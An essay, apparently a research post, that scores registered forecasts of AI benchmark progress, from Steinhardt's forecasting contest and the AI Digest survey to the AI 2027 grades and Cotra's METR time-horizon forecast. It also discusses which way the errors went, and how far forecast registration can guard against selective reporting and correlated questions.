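In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

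Google published the MATH score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters' 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. The answer to a question about the record on a single day can depend on this kind of accident of timing. Asking when the record would pass 50% would have made the forecast less sensitive to it.

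The contest's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result without the limit. He was fairly sure that his range for MATH would still have missed. Steinhardt had paid a group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that distribution.

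Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both forecasts were good. He had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, so he could check his reasoning. He had identified most of the sources but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Generalist forecasters with strong track records did much worse in a tournament. In mid-2022 they had put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, and the best score passed that a year early.

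The scoring also depended on which results were eligible. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but Steinhardt excluded that method because its training data broke the contest's rules. Some weeks after the deadline, a system that could run code reached 84.3%, and readers argued over whether such a result would count on the forecasting site Metaculus. One reader pointed out that a program can try a thousand possible answers, so the test would no longer measure the same ability.

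The largest recent exercise is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, and which Epoch AI scored. The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, with a skill of 0.94 on RE-Bench, 0.74 on OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 0.57 on Cybench and 0.23 on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Pimpale and colleagues' formula came slightly closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but was much further off on RE-Bench.

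The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error. The starting score came from OpenAI's own tests and the final one from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower results. Epoch AI's analyst had also expected a higher score, writing in May 2025 that it would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

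Forecasts about the world outside benchmarks were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of them, persuasion, from its framework, so that question had no answer. It raised the level in the other three, to which the median forecasts had given 60%, 30% and 65%. Their Brier score is

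(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. With three questions, this hardly separates a good forecaster from a bad one.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result, compared with only 58% of those for revenue. The benchmark figure is limited evidence of good calibration, because the 130 or so people who gave a range for a given benchmark were all judged against the same result. If OpenAI or Google had released one stronger model in December, many of them would have been wrong at once.

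### Grading a forecast after the fact

A dated forecast can still leave its grader a lot of freedom. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. Progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category and 75% when averaged over individual predictions, with a median of 84%. They favored averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, and they did not want one topic to count for nearly half the grade. Their argument is reasonable and led to the less flattering figure, but they made it after seeing the results.

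The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast counts as the registered one. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, adjusted to match the scenario's dates, which makes that forecast almost exact. The horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error, so a reader who saw only the graph would call the forecast too aggressive. Both forecasts were public before the outcome, but seeing the first required running the model's code.

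Other predictions were easier to grade. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but the company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The benchmark behind Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 saturated during the forecast period. On 14 January she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and she estimated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, though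 with a very wide interval.

Cotra did not take the exact figure literally and put more weight on the results behind it. The suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March she wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She left the January forecast in place, so readers can score both forecasts.

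Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November, using a suite with longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the new horizons reach about a work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and double every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the January median was too low by

log₂(40 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.7 doublings

The trend forecast of 20 hours was too low by a full doubling, so Cotra's adjustment was in the right direction but too small. Her revised guess may also prove accurate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 12 hours of early February would grow to about 96 hours by the end of December. The January forecast's skill relative to the trend is about 0.3 if the year ends at 40 hours and about 0.1 if it ends at 96.

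These scores assume that 24 hours on the old suite is equivalent to 24 hours on the new one, which Costa's comparison of two earlier versions gives reason to doubt. ErnestScribbler also found a possible error of a factor of 2.3, which is larger than the factor of 1.7 between Cotra's median and 40 hours. The direction of the miss seems fairly safe, because results on the old suite already pointed the same way in February, but its size is much less certain.

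*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) ran into the same limit. It relates time horizons to a general capability score with a formula based on 14 reasoning models (R² = 0.977). On 7 April, before METR had measured Claude Mythos, it predicted a horizon of about 16 hours. METR considers its estimates unreliable above that level, so a measurement could have shown that the forecast was much too high, but could hardly have shown by how much it was too low. The saturation rule in the table above covers such cases and would have applied within months.

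### Which way the errors went

In this table, "too slow" means that progress outran the forecast.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | One of six groups charted | Close, but lower on the easiest group | Mostly about right |
| Ruan and colleagues, new models in 2024 | Eleven formulas | Close on most tasks tested | Mostly about right |
| Contest, MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
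| Contest, MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too slow |
| Contest, video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too slow |
| Contest, recognising manipulated images, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too fast |
| Steinhardt, MATH, June 2023 | Full distribution | 41st percentile | Slightly too fast |
| Steinhardt, MMLU, June 2023 | Full distribution | 66th percentile | Slightly too slow |
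| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Survey, RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Survey, Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Survey, OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Survey, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Cotra, time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too slow so far |

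Of the 13 forecasts that rest on judgement, seven were too slow, four were too fast and two were about right. The largest misses were all on the slow side. If people who forecast AI progress mainly made choices that bring dates forward, most of these forecasts should have been too fast. The survey is the strongest evidence against this, because half of its participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they underestimated two of the five benchmarks by more than ten points. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

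The forecasts that were too slow may share a cause. Minerva used step-by-step reasoning and much more mathematical training data, and the models of 2025 used reinforcement learning at a larger scale than before. A forecaster who extends a trend from before such a change will predict too little progress, however carefully they choose the curve. In a period without such changes, forecasts could instead be too high. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

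All these forecasts look ahead by about a year, and most concern benchmark scores. They help little in judging a forecast of when AI will automate research, because that forecaster also has to guess what the milestone requires. Someone could underestimate the scores on every benchmark and still expect the milestone earlier than it arrives.

### What registration leaves unsolved

Thirteen forecasts are also fewer than they look. The survey's five benchmark questions depended on many of the same models, so a surprise in one was likely to be a surprise in others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five questions carry as much information as

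5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. Many registered questions also have no usable answer yet. When Open Philanthropy examined 111 AI questions on Metaculus in June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously.

People also remember the forecasts that came true. A contest protects against this because its organisers publish the full list of questions and score every one. A lone forecaster can register twenty forecasts and later mention only the best. If each has a 10% chance of being impressively close by luck, the chance that at least one will be is

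1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A date stamp shows that a forecast came before the outcome, but readers also need to know what else the same person registered. Hofman and colleagues add that the most careful researchers may be the most likely to register, so if registered forecasts did turn out better than others, registration might not be the reason.

Registering a forecast also does not improve the model behind it. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers can register a measure that is a poor stand-in for what matters in practice, or a test on unrepresentative data. Early publication of the sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons made its failure easy to see but did not make the forecast more accurate.
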